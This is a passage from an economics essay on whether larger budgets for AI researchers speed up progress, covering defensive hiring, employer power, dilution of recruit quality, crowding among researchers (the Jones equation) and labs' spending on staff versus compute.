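These are correlations, and a maturing industry might have both larger research budgets and fewer start-ups even if no firm hired defensively. Better evidence of defensive hiring is that the link between research budgets and fewer start-ups weakens where researchers are easier to find, and disappears at a supply elasticity of about 0.9.

That result depends on how well the study measures elasticity. It tracks inventors across 132 fields of patenting and finds that a 1 per cent rise in the market value of a field's patents attracts 0.14 per cent more inventors. The figure fell from 0.17 before 1996 to 0.07 afterwards. If 0.14 were the elasticity of supply with respect to pay, almost all extra spending would go into higher pay. But it measures how inventors move between fields within a year in response to the value of patents, not to pay. If a 1 per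 cent rise in that value raises inventors' pay by only 0.3 per cent, the elasticity with respect to pay is nearly 0.5.

Estimates for single fields also vary implausibly. Electronic circuitry has the highest elasticity, at 2.27, and static stores, which covers computer memory, has almost the lowest, at 0.016. Using wages in research occupations instead of patent values gives an elasticity of 2.6, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 7.

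Defensive hiring is also less attractive in AI than in the model, where each industry has one established company that gets the full benefit of keeping newcomers out. If several labs gain when a start-up cannot hire, the lab that bids up pay bears the full cost for only part of the benefit. High pay has not kept start-ups from hiring in China, where small AI companies match or exceed the big firms' cash pay and also offer shares, according to ChinaTechNews. However, such reports would not include founders who may have given up before hiring anyone.

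### Employers that hold pay down

Employers can also keep pay low even when researchers are scarce. From about 2005 to 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other Silicon Valley companies had agreements not to approach each other's staff. An engineer who was not looking for a new job was therefore less likely to hear what a rival would pay, and the employer had less reason to offer a raise. The US Department of Justice sued in 2010, and the companies agreed to stop. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 64,000 employees.

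Matthew Gibson, in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), compared salaries at these companies with those at other firms before and after the investigation, and estimated that the agreements had lowered salaries by 5.6 per cent. When such agreements end, pay rises even though researchers have become no scarcer. But AI pay has recently risen by far more than 5.6 per cent, so the end of collusion on that scale could explain only a small part of the increase.

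Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too soon, give an employer power over its staff even without any agreement between rivals. Anthropic employees held unvested stock units worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee. A rival that wants to hire someone with $16 million at stake may have to offer $20 million to make them $4 million better off. Headline offers can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a researcher gains by moving.

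### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Junior and senior pay | Vacancies | Tenure | Pay after a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising demand | Both rise | Persist while pay catches up | Short while labs pay differently | People who stay soon catch up |
| Star pay | The gap widens | Hard to fill only at the top | No clear change | Large, lasting gains for a few |
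| Payment for know-how | Extra pay for staff of leading labs, even juniors | Aimed at particular rivals' staff | Short | Large gains soon after leaving a leading lab, small ones later |
| Defensive hiring | Rises for anyone a start-up could use | Start-ups struggle to fill posts | Long at established firms | Gains from joining an established firm |
| Employer power | Both stay low | Persist without pay rises | Long | Large gains for the few who move |

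Hiring patterns suggest that top researchers are the scarcest. Anthropic's technical hiring has shifted away from juniors, and Chinese companies have lost interest in mid-tier candidates. If competent people were scarce at every level, labs would have more reason to hire and train beginners. But AI systems that do junior work also give labs a reason to hire fewer beginners, so star pay is not necessarily the cause of the shift. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that the most sought-after AI researchers in Israel get NIS 50,000 to 90,000 a month plus options. That is 7 to 92 per cent more than the average for generative AI developers in the first half of 2025, though some of the gap may be due to a general rise in pay since then.

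A fast-growing lab always has many vacancies, so their number is not very informative. Data on how long each post stays open and whether the employer raises its offer in the meantime would be more useful. A post that stays open for a year at the same salary suggests either a tight budget or an employer that prefers a vacancy to giving everyone a raise.

Staff turnover varies widely between Chinese labs. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. Hardly any core staff have left DeepSeek, even though outside offers start at 20 million yuan. DeepSeek may match those offers, or its researchers may like working there. Globes reports that researchers often choose an employer for its research problems, colleagues and computing resources. A lab that is weaker in these areas has to pay more for the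 same person, so a very large offer may partly make up for a less attractive job.

The best evidence on pay after a move also comes from China. In late 2025 a large technology company offered core engineers at leading start-ups three times their salaries, and the start-ups raised pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them. People who stayed caught up with those who left. Rising demand for their skills could explain this, but so could start-ups paying to keep their secrets from rivals. Data on researchers who left a leading lab two or three years ago could separate these explanations. If they earn as much as people who left last month, labs are mainly paying for skill. If they earn much less, labs are mainly paying for fresh knowledge of their rivals' methods.

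## Whether the next recruit is less able than the last

A lab that hires the best people first has to accept weaker ones as it grows, even if all of them are competent. How much this reduces what extra money buys depends on the ability of the marginal researcher, the one the lab would hire only with a larger budget. That person may be much weaker than the average researcher.

### Hiring from the top down

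Economists often use the Pareto distribution to describe very unequal quantities such as wealth. If ability follows this distribution, the share of candidates whose ability exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a). A larger tail exponent a makes exceptional people rarer. Doubling the ability required cuts the number of people who qualify to a quarter when a is 2, and to an eighth when a is 3.

Suppose a lab ranks N candidates correctly, hires the best n, and gets research from each in proportion to ability. Then:

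- output of the candidate ranked m: proportional to (N/m)^(1/a)
- total output of the best n: proportional to N^(1/a) × n^(1−1/a)
- output of the last recruit: (1 − 1/a) times the average

Summing the first line over all n recruits gives the second, and comparing the last recruit with the average gives the third. The formulas hold only when a is above 1. They leave out duplicated work, which can waste effort even among equally able researchers.

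| Hiring method | Extra research from twice as many researchers | Last recruit's output relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Best first, a = 1.5 | 26% | One third |
| Best first, a = 2 | 41% | Half |
| Best first, a = 3 | 59% | Two thirds |
| At random | 100% | Equal |

Random hiring avoids dilution, but it yields much less research than hiring the best candidates first. In a pool of 10,000 candidates where a is 2 and the weakest person produces one unit of research a year, the best 100 produce about 2,000 units a year, the next 100 about 830, and a random 100 about 200. The second hundred are less than half as productive as the first, but about four times as productive as people picked at random.

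Real labs fall between these cases, because papers, interviews and references reveal only part of a candidate's ability. Suppose ability is the product of a part the lab can see and an unrelated part it cannot. If the visible part has a tail exponent of 4, doubling the staff yields 68 per cent more research, however unequal the hidden part is. Luck also makes candidates harder to rank. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, show that tougher selection can lower the average skill of the people selected when extreme results depend more on luck than on skill.

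A single lab can avoid lowering the average ability of its staff by outbidding its rivals for researchers as good as those it already has. The rivals then have to replace those researchers with weaker candidates, so average ability across the field still falls.

Hiring less able researchers wastes less money if pay reflects ability. A recruit who does half as much research as a colleague for half the pay costs the same per unit of research. The lab gets less research for its money when it has to pay weaker recruits nearly as much as stronger ones.

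### How much of the inequality is ability

Researchers differ greatly in how much they produce. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who expect to achieve a lot with extra money or time should be willing to give up more, so their answers indicate how productive they think they are.

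Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th, given the same funding and time. In narrower fields, and after further adjustments, the ratio was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because careless answers to hypothetical questions look like differences in productivity. We also cannot infer the tail exponent from these ratios, because they compare strong professors with weak ones, whereas an AI lab mostly chooses among strong candidates.

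Inventors' incomes give a rough estimate of how unequal researchers' ability is. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax returns and found that the top 1 per cent of inventors received more than 22 per cent of all inventors' income. A Pareto distribution with that much inequality has an exponent of about 1.5. Inventors with highly cited patents earn much more than others, so income partly reflects the quality of their work. But income also reflects luck and business success, so ability is probably less unequal than income.

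Luck alone can make output very unequal. If 1,000 equally able researchers each have a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, about ten will make all of that year's breakthroughs. The next recruit would have the same 1 per cent chance, so hiring more people would not lower the expected number of breakthroughs per researcher.

One way to separate ability from luck is to measure ability before a career begins. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.3 per cent more citations later in life. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of the ten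 best doctoral programmes. That comparison is less reliable than the publication results because only about nine of the 4,710 won the prize. An 11-point difference, which is one standard deviation, corresponds to about a third more publications. Early talent therefore matters, but far too little to explain 29-fold differences between professors.

Resources and training also explain some of the differences in researchers' output. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that productivity accounts for only about half the variation in professors' output, and even that half may include advantages that successful people accumulate, such as better students. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) found that graduates of the eight leading American economics programmes published 60 to 75 per cent more, adjusted for impact, than comparable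 graduates of other American programmes. If good training causes that gap, a lab that trains its recruits well can partly make up for their being less able.

New recruits can be less able on average than existing staff even if each year's intake is as good as the one before, because many of the weaker scientists in earlier intakes have already left. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that abler scientists keep publishing for longer, which makes it easy to miss that the quality of a scientist's work declines over a career.

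### Dilution as research has grown

The share of American workers in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. In a later version (2026), they put the fall at 53 per cent between 1960 and 2021. If this is right, some of the decline in research productivity that economists attribute to ideas getting harder to find comes from recruiting less able researchers, and that part will stop once the share of workers in research stops growing.

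If average ability halved while the share tripled, the Pareto formula gives an exponent of about 1.6. But the estimate relies heavily on the widening gap between high and low earners, which Ekerdt and Wu interpret as a sign that ability has become more varied. Disproportionately high pay for stars would widen that gap even if nobody's ability changed, and their method would then overstate the fall in average ability.

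Ekerdt and Wu also present evidence from test scores and patents that suggests newer researchers are less able on average. Americans who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test if they belonged to a survey group first interviewed in 1997 rather than one first interviewed in 1979. Other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 42 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu note that later inventors may have less relevant experience rather than less ability, because there is now more to learn before inventing anything.

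Most of the estimated decline in researchers' ability came from the expansion of higher education, which brought less able people into the pool of graduates. The share of graduates who became researchers fell. An AI hiring boom would be different because higher salaries would mainly draw on people who already have degrees. The better guide to its effect is how researchers compare with graduates who could do either research or other work.

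Ekerdt and Wu looked at people who changed jobs, assuming they are closest to the margin. In the Current Population Survey, workers who left science and engineering had earned about 15 per cent less than those who stayed. If the marginal researcher is also 15 per cent less productive than the average one, doubling the number of researchers yields about 80 per cent more research. This dilution is much milder than the Pareto exponents of 1.5 or 1.6 imply, though pay may vary less than productivity. People who moved into science and engineering had earned about 22 per cent more than the colleagues they left behind, so the field was not recruiting other occupations' weakest workers.

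There is more direct evidence from Denmark, where Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a policy change in 2002 expanded enrolment.

### California's smaller classes

In 1996 California paid its schools to cut classes for the youngest children from about 30 pupils to 20, which cost more than $1 billion a year. The programme created 25,000 teaching posts in two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had never taught or were not fully certified, and some experienced teachers left poor districts for the new jobs in richer ones. Starting pay for teachers rose no faster than that of other young women with degrees, so the state was trying to hire far more people without making the job more attractive.

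Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, compared test scores across schools, years and grades to separate the effect of smaller classes from that of weaker teaching. Having ten fewer pupils in a class raised mathematics scores by about 0.10 standard deviations of schools' average scores, and reading scores by about 0.06. Having a first-year teacher, rather than one with at least two years' experience, lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. A child who moved from an experienced teacher's class to a new teacher's class with ten fewer pupils therefore gained nothing.

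But most children did not get a new teacher, so the programme as a whole still helped.

| Effect on mathematics scores | By 1997 | By 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.172 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Fewer certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Net effect | +0.116 | +0.167 |

Weaker teaching at first cancelled about 8 per cent of the gain from smaller classes. In schools where most pupils were poor and black or Hispanic, it cancelled about 13 per cent. An earlier version of the research, Jepsen and Rivkin's *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, had found a larger effect, with worse teaching cancelling some or all of the gains in schools with mostly black pupils.

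The loss from inexperience shrank quickly. Second-year teachers lowered pupils' mathematics achievement by only about a fifth as much as first-year teachers did. The share of teachers in their first year also fell, from 12 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2001. The share without full certification stayed at about 12 per cent, well above its level before the programme, but certification made less difference to pupils than experience did.

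Jepsen and Rivkin also checked whether teachers hired in the years of heaviest recruitment were worse than those hired later, and found no consistent difference. This is evidence against a lasting drop in teacher quality, but it isn't decisive, because statewide tests began only in the 1997–98 school year, after the largest wave of hiring.

AI labs may have a harder time with new recruits than California's schools did. A weak teacher affects mainly one class, while a weak researcher can use up scarce compute and the time of colleagues who have to check the work. Most teachers also learn the job within a year or two, but learning to lead a large training run takes much longer. California's experience is still encouraging for recruits who run experiments under supervision, because much of what looks like low ability in their first year may be inexperience.

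### Talented people who never enter research

Hiring the most able candidates first makes later recruits less able only if the best candidates are already in research, and many are not. Bell and colleagues found that American children whose parents were in the top 1 per cent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

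These missing inventors do not seem to be weaker than the existing ones. Women and people from poor families who become inventors produce patents with about as much impact as those of other inventors. If only the most gifted of them overcame the obstacles to the career, their patents would have more impact on average. Bell and colleagues conclude that many potential star inventors never consider the career because they grow up without meeting any inventors.

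In the Pareto model, research output depends on the size of the candidate pool as well as the number of recruits. If both double, and the new candidates are as good as the old ones, output doubles too. When a is 2, doubling only the pool raises output by 41 per cent, as does doubling only the number of recruits.

But higher salaries are a poor way to reach these people. In Bell and colleagues' model, better pay affects only those who already know about the career. If people can predict how well they will do, higher pay mostly attracts those who were unsure whether inventing was worthwhile, because the stars would have entered anyway. Inventors with the most cited 1 per cent of patents earn over $1 million a year in their forties. Introducing children to invention attracts future stars as well, but they need decades to grow up and do their best work.

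Talented adults and teenagers are a quicker source of researchers. Agarwal and Gaule compared Olympiad competitors with the same scores and found that those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries. The competitors from low-income countries also published 34 per cent less and received 56 per cent fewer citations. A recruiter could find such people in public lists of Olympiad results.

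The gain might be modest. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that closing the gap with rich countries would raise the competitors' total publications by about 10 per cent and citations by 17 per cent. Some of the missing mathematicians may also be doing valuable work elsewhere, or may have trained harder for the contest than equally talented rivals. But the estimate covers only people who reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but won 64 per cent of the gold medals, which suggests that much more talent in poorer countries never gets that far.

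### What this implies for AI labs

The labs have shifted away from junior and mid-tier candidates, perhaps because they expect weaker recruits to add little. AI systems that do junior work could also explain part of the shift.

Researchers often attribute the difference between good and outstanding colleagues to research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Success in AI research therefore depends at least partly on the idea and not only on luck. The finding also means that experts' taste is far from perfect, and that AI tools might narrow the gap between researchers.

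A lab can limit the loss from hiring less able researchers by letting those who are best at choosing experiments choose them for everyone. Suppose 30 per cent of one researcher's ideas work and 15 per cent of a new recruit's do. If each runs 20 experiments a year on their own ideas, the first researcher gets six successes and the recruit gets three. If the recruit tests the first researcher's spare ideas instead, and these are just as good, each gets six. The arrangement stops working once the lab has more recruits than its best people can supply with good ideas.

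A lab could measure dilution directly by comparing how often experiments proposed by people hired in different years improved its models. It would have to compare people after the same length of time at the lab and include those who have since left, because the veterans who remain are a selected group.

Doubling the whole field's number of researchers within a few years would, at a reasonable guess, raise research output by 40 to 80 per cent, before allowing for duplicated work or scarce compute. The increase would be about 40 per cent if ability is very unequal (an exponent of 2) and labs rank candidates perfectly. It would be about 80 per cent if the productivity gap between marginal and average researchers is as small as the pay gap between people who leave science and engineering and people who stay. A single lab that can outbid its rivals might gain more than 80 per cent.

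## Whether more researchers get in each other's way

Twice as many equally able researchers may make less than twice as much progress, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this crowding, or "stepping on toes". It is hard to measure because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which also lowers progress per researcher.

### One equation, two kinds of slowdown

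In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that keeps these two effects apart. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the speed at which A rises. A doubles when the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage rate of improvement, L^λ × A^(−β).

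The exponent λ describes how the number of researchers working now affects the rate of progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve algorithms twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve them 41 per cent faster, and if it is zero, the extra researchers make no difference. The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect that rate. If β is 0.5, the percentage improvement a given staff can make in a year falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

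Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each started with 100 researchers who improved the efficiency of its algorithms by 10 per cent a year. Each lab now has 200 researchers, and its algorithms are twice as efficient as they were at the start. Efficiency now improves by 14 per cent a year at both labs, so progress per researcher has fallen by 29 per cent. It fell at Alder because researchers get in each other's way (λ = 0.5, β = 0), and at Birch because the remaining ideas are harder to find (λ = 1, β = 0.5).

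| Yearly improvement | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with 100 researchers | 10% | 10% |
| Now, with 200 researchers | 14% | 14% |
| Now, if the lab had 400 researchers | 20% | 28% |
| With 200 researchers, after efficiency doubles again | 14% | 10% |

The labs have identical records, but Birch has a much better reason to hire. Another 200 people would add 14 percentage points to its yearly improvement, compared with 6 at Alder. Birch would then use up its easier ideas sooner, so the gain would fade. In the first year or so, the gain from hiring depends mainly on λ.

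### How crowding arises

The simplest reason researchers get in each other's way is that they duplicate work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that a company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by repeating what it already does, whereas making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

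Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will test about 63 different ideas, and 200 will test about 87. Doubling the number of researchers therefore gets only 37 per cent more ideas tested. A manager can prevent this duplication within a lab by assigning ideas, but nobody assigns them across rival labs.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI systems did research and wrote papers about it. A single automated lab wrote 40 papers, one after another, and reached 78.2 per cent accuracy on a mathematics test. Three labs working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 per cent, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, at a total cost of $280 instead of $92. The parallel labs did, however, reach intermediate levels of accuracy sooner. Duplicated work is probably not the whole reason the gain was small, because the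 last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

Labs also knowingly duplicate work when the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million to the first lab that makes it, and each attempt costs $20 million. If the labs have equal chances of winning, up to five can try without expecting a loss. The field may then spend $100 million on a discovery that one lab could have made for $20 million, though five attempts will probably succeed sooner than one. Secrecy adds to the duplication. A lab that rediscovers a rival's secret still benefits from it, so extra researchers can speed up one lab by more than they speed up the field.

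Large teams also spend more time on coordination. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190. If each researcher spends 1 per cent of their time on each colleague, the team of 10 does the work of 9.1 people and the team of 20 does the work of 16.2, which is 78 per cent more. Managers can reduce coordination time by dividing a project into separate parts, but somebody then has to fit the parts together.

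Finally, some steps have to happen in order. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for frontier models can take three months or more. Suppose a project needs one three-month run and nine months of work that can be divided freely among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the total time from twelve months to seven and a half, which is 60 per cent faster, but the project will take at least three months however many researchers work on it. The lab can do other work during the run, but it cannot start on improvements that depend on the result.

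These limits tighten as a field grows, but the Jones equation keeps λ constant and so allows any speed of progress, given enough people. Trammell objects that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an alternative in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. If λ starts at 0.75, doubling effort speeds up progress by 68 per cent in the Jones equation and 52 per cent in the logarithmic one. Multiplying effort by ten million speeds it up 178,000-fold in the Jones equation and 13-fold in the logarithmic one. The choice of equation therefore matters much more for forecasts about vast numbers of AI researchers than for a lab that wants to double its staff. Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing up their work.

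### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research has become less productive. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

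An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), includes figures for the whole American economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Growth per unit of research effort has therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

The size of the decline depends on whose research is counted. For Moore's Law, research productivity fell 8-fold between 1971 and 2014 if we count only the part of each company's R&D that seems to concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader definition. If we count only Intel's research, it fell 347-fold, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Research productivity falls on every definition, but counting only a few companies can greatly exaggerate the decline when they grow much faster than their field.

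Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. Measuring effort in dollars would count rising pay as extra research and exaggerate the fall in research productivity.

This method also adjusts for the ability of recruits, if weaker ones earn less. Suppose graduates earn $100,000 on average, and a lab with ten researchers earning $200,000 each hires ten more at $100,000 each. The lab's headcount doubles, but Bloom and colleagues would record a rise from 20 effective researchers to 30. Their figures for research effort therefore already allow for quality dilution, so choosing a lower λ to reflect it would count it twice. Ekerdt and Wu doubt that the adjustment is large enough, because pay may fall less than productivity as recruits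 get weaker.

The adjustment for rising pay is less complete, because dividing research spending by graduates' pay removes only the increases that researchers share with other graduates. Suppose AI labs double their payroll and get 26 per cent more people at 59 per cent higher pay, while other graduates earn the same as before. The method would record a doubling of research effort, and the higher pay would look like a fall in research productivity. Dividing by the researchers' own average pay would avoid this but give a plain headcount, with no allowance for ability, so neither measure of effort is satisfactory for a single booming field.

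### Where λ = 3/4 comes from

In their main results, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so they attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find. They chose 1 because their measure of effort already allowed for weaker recruits, a lower λ would shrink the decline but not reverse it, and economists had not agreed on an alternative. One economist, Michael Kremer, had even considered a λ above 1, which is possible if researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Bloom and colleagues did expect more crowding when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually.

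They used a λ of 3/4 only to check how much their results depended on the value of λ. At 3/4, crowding explains some of the decline in research productivity that had been attributed to ideas getting harder to find, and the estimate of β for the American economy falls from 3.1 to 2.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 3/4 as its main assumption, which means that a hundred times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast.

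*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study by Jones and Williams as evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu's argument that about half of the apparent crowding is due to a fall in researchers' average ability. If they are right, and the additional researchers are as good as the existing ones, λ should rise from 0.75 to about 0.87, halfway to 1. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by 83 per cent instead of 68.

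### Why the data rarely separate λ from β

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate both exponents from Bloom and colleagues' American data for 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so almost any value from zero to 3 would fit, including zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

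The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate. When research effort keeps growing but efficiency improves at a constant percentage rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then λ × growth in effort = β × growth in efficiency, so λ/β is growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort. Economists call this ratio the return to research effort. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if effort is permanently 1 per cent higher. Erdil and colleagues estimate it at about 0.25 for the American economy.

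Erdil and colleagues had more success separating the exponents for Stockfish, a free chess program that its contributors have improved steadily since 2013. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing it needed to play equally well, and research effort by how many tests of proposed changes the contributors ran each day. Testing had varied more independently of progress than national research effort had. They estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08 for λ. At that value of λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31 per cent.

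This is one of the few cases where anyone has measured λ for software instead of assuming it. But tests are closer to experimental compute than to people, so doubling the tests is not the same as doubling the programmers. Contributors may also run more tests when the program seems ready to improve, which would make testing look more effective than it is.

Forecasts about AI nevertheless use the Stockfish estimate. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, combines a λ of 0.4 with an assumption that 1 per cent more spending brings 0.35 per cent more research labour, which corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 0.54. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives 0.14, so doubling the money for software research speeds up progress by only 10 per cent. This is a sensible way to combine crowding with rising pay, but the figure used for crowding among AI researchers comes from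 tests of a chess program.

### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return to AI research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. For algorithmic progress they had only one average growth rate in each area, so they had to combine it with prior assumptions about λ and β. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, but the 90 per cent range for reinforcement learning alone is 0.4 to 2.7.

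The separate exponents are much less believable than the ratio. The average λ across the three areas is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate either exponent well.

Chan and colleagues use these averages to calculate that if AI systems did all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This result depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.4, the speedup would take about four and a half years.

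Counts of papers or authors are a poor guide to research effort. The residual connection, a standard component of language models, came from work on computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Counts also miss people who stop publishing when they join a company, as many academics in AI have done. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return are too high if this uncounted effort grew faster than the counted effort, and too low if it grew more slowly.

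Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If compute makes up two thirds of the research budget, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, so the return was just under 1. But the record covers only three years, and OpenAI also benefited from research done elsewhere.

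Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They chose threefold for effort because lab staff and the world's stock of AI chips had each grown at roughly that rate, and they do not know how labs divide their spending. The estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all improvements combined, which would put the return anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

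Even a reliable estimate of 1 for the return would not be enough for a hiring decision, because λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.4. The table compares these two possibilities for a field in which effort and efficiency both triple every year. In each column, research effort suddenly doubles relative to what it would otherwise have been, and stays at twice that level.

| Effect of doubled research effort | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.4 |
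|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress at first | +100% | +32% |
| Efficiency after one year | +67% | +31% |
| Efficiency after three years | +96% | +69% |
| Efficiency in the long run | +100% | +100% |

The eventual gain is the same, but the gain after one year is more than twice as large in the first column. λ therefore matters much more to a funder who needs results soon than to one who can wait ten years.

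If research effort across the field doubled within a year or two, a λ between 0.4 and 0.75 seems plausible. The 0.4 comes from the chess program, and the 0.75 is a common assumption that nobody has measured in AI. Progress would then be 32 to 68 per cent faster at first, assuming that compute doubles too. A sudden doubling probably belongs near the bottom of the range, because labs would have little time to reorganise and divide up the work.

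Experiments could narrow this range. Trammell suggests giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. All the teams would start from the same algorithms, so differences in their early progress would mainly reflect λ. However, crowding among AI agents may differ from crowding among people, since copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas but can share their results almost instantly. For human researchers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

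## How compute changes the value of a researcher

The estimate that doubling research effort speeds up AI progress by 32 to 68 per cent assumes that compute and the number of researchers both double. If a lab hires more people without buying more chips, each researcher has less compute for testing ideas. If it buys chips but cannot hire, the same people have to plan and interpret many more experiments. An extra researcher's value therefore depends on how much compute the lab has and on how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other.

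### What labs spend on people and on chips

Epoch AI broke down 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports, while the Chinese figures come from stock market filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
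| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Excluding customer-related and other costs, staff made up 25 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai. Researchers' share was smaller, because these companies also employ salespeople and managers.

Anthropic now spends far more on compute than on people. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of its $17.0 billion revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). That is nearly $10 billion, more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the whole first half of the year. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third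 quarter, about a tenth of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

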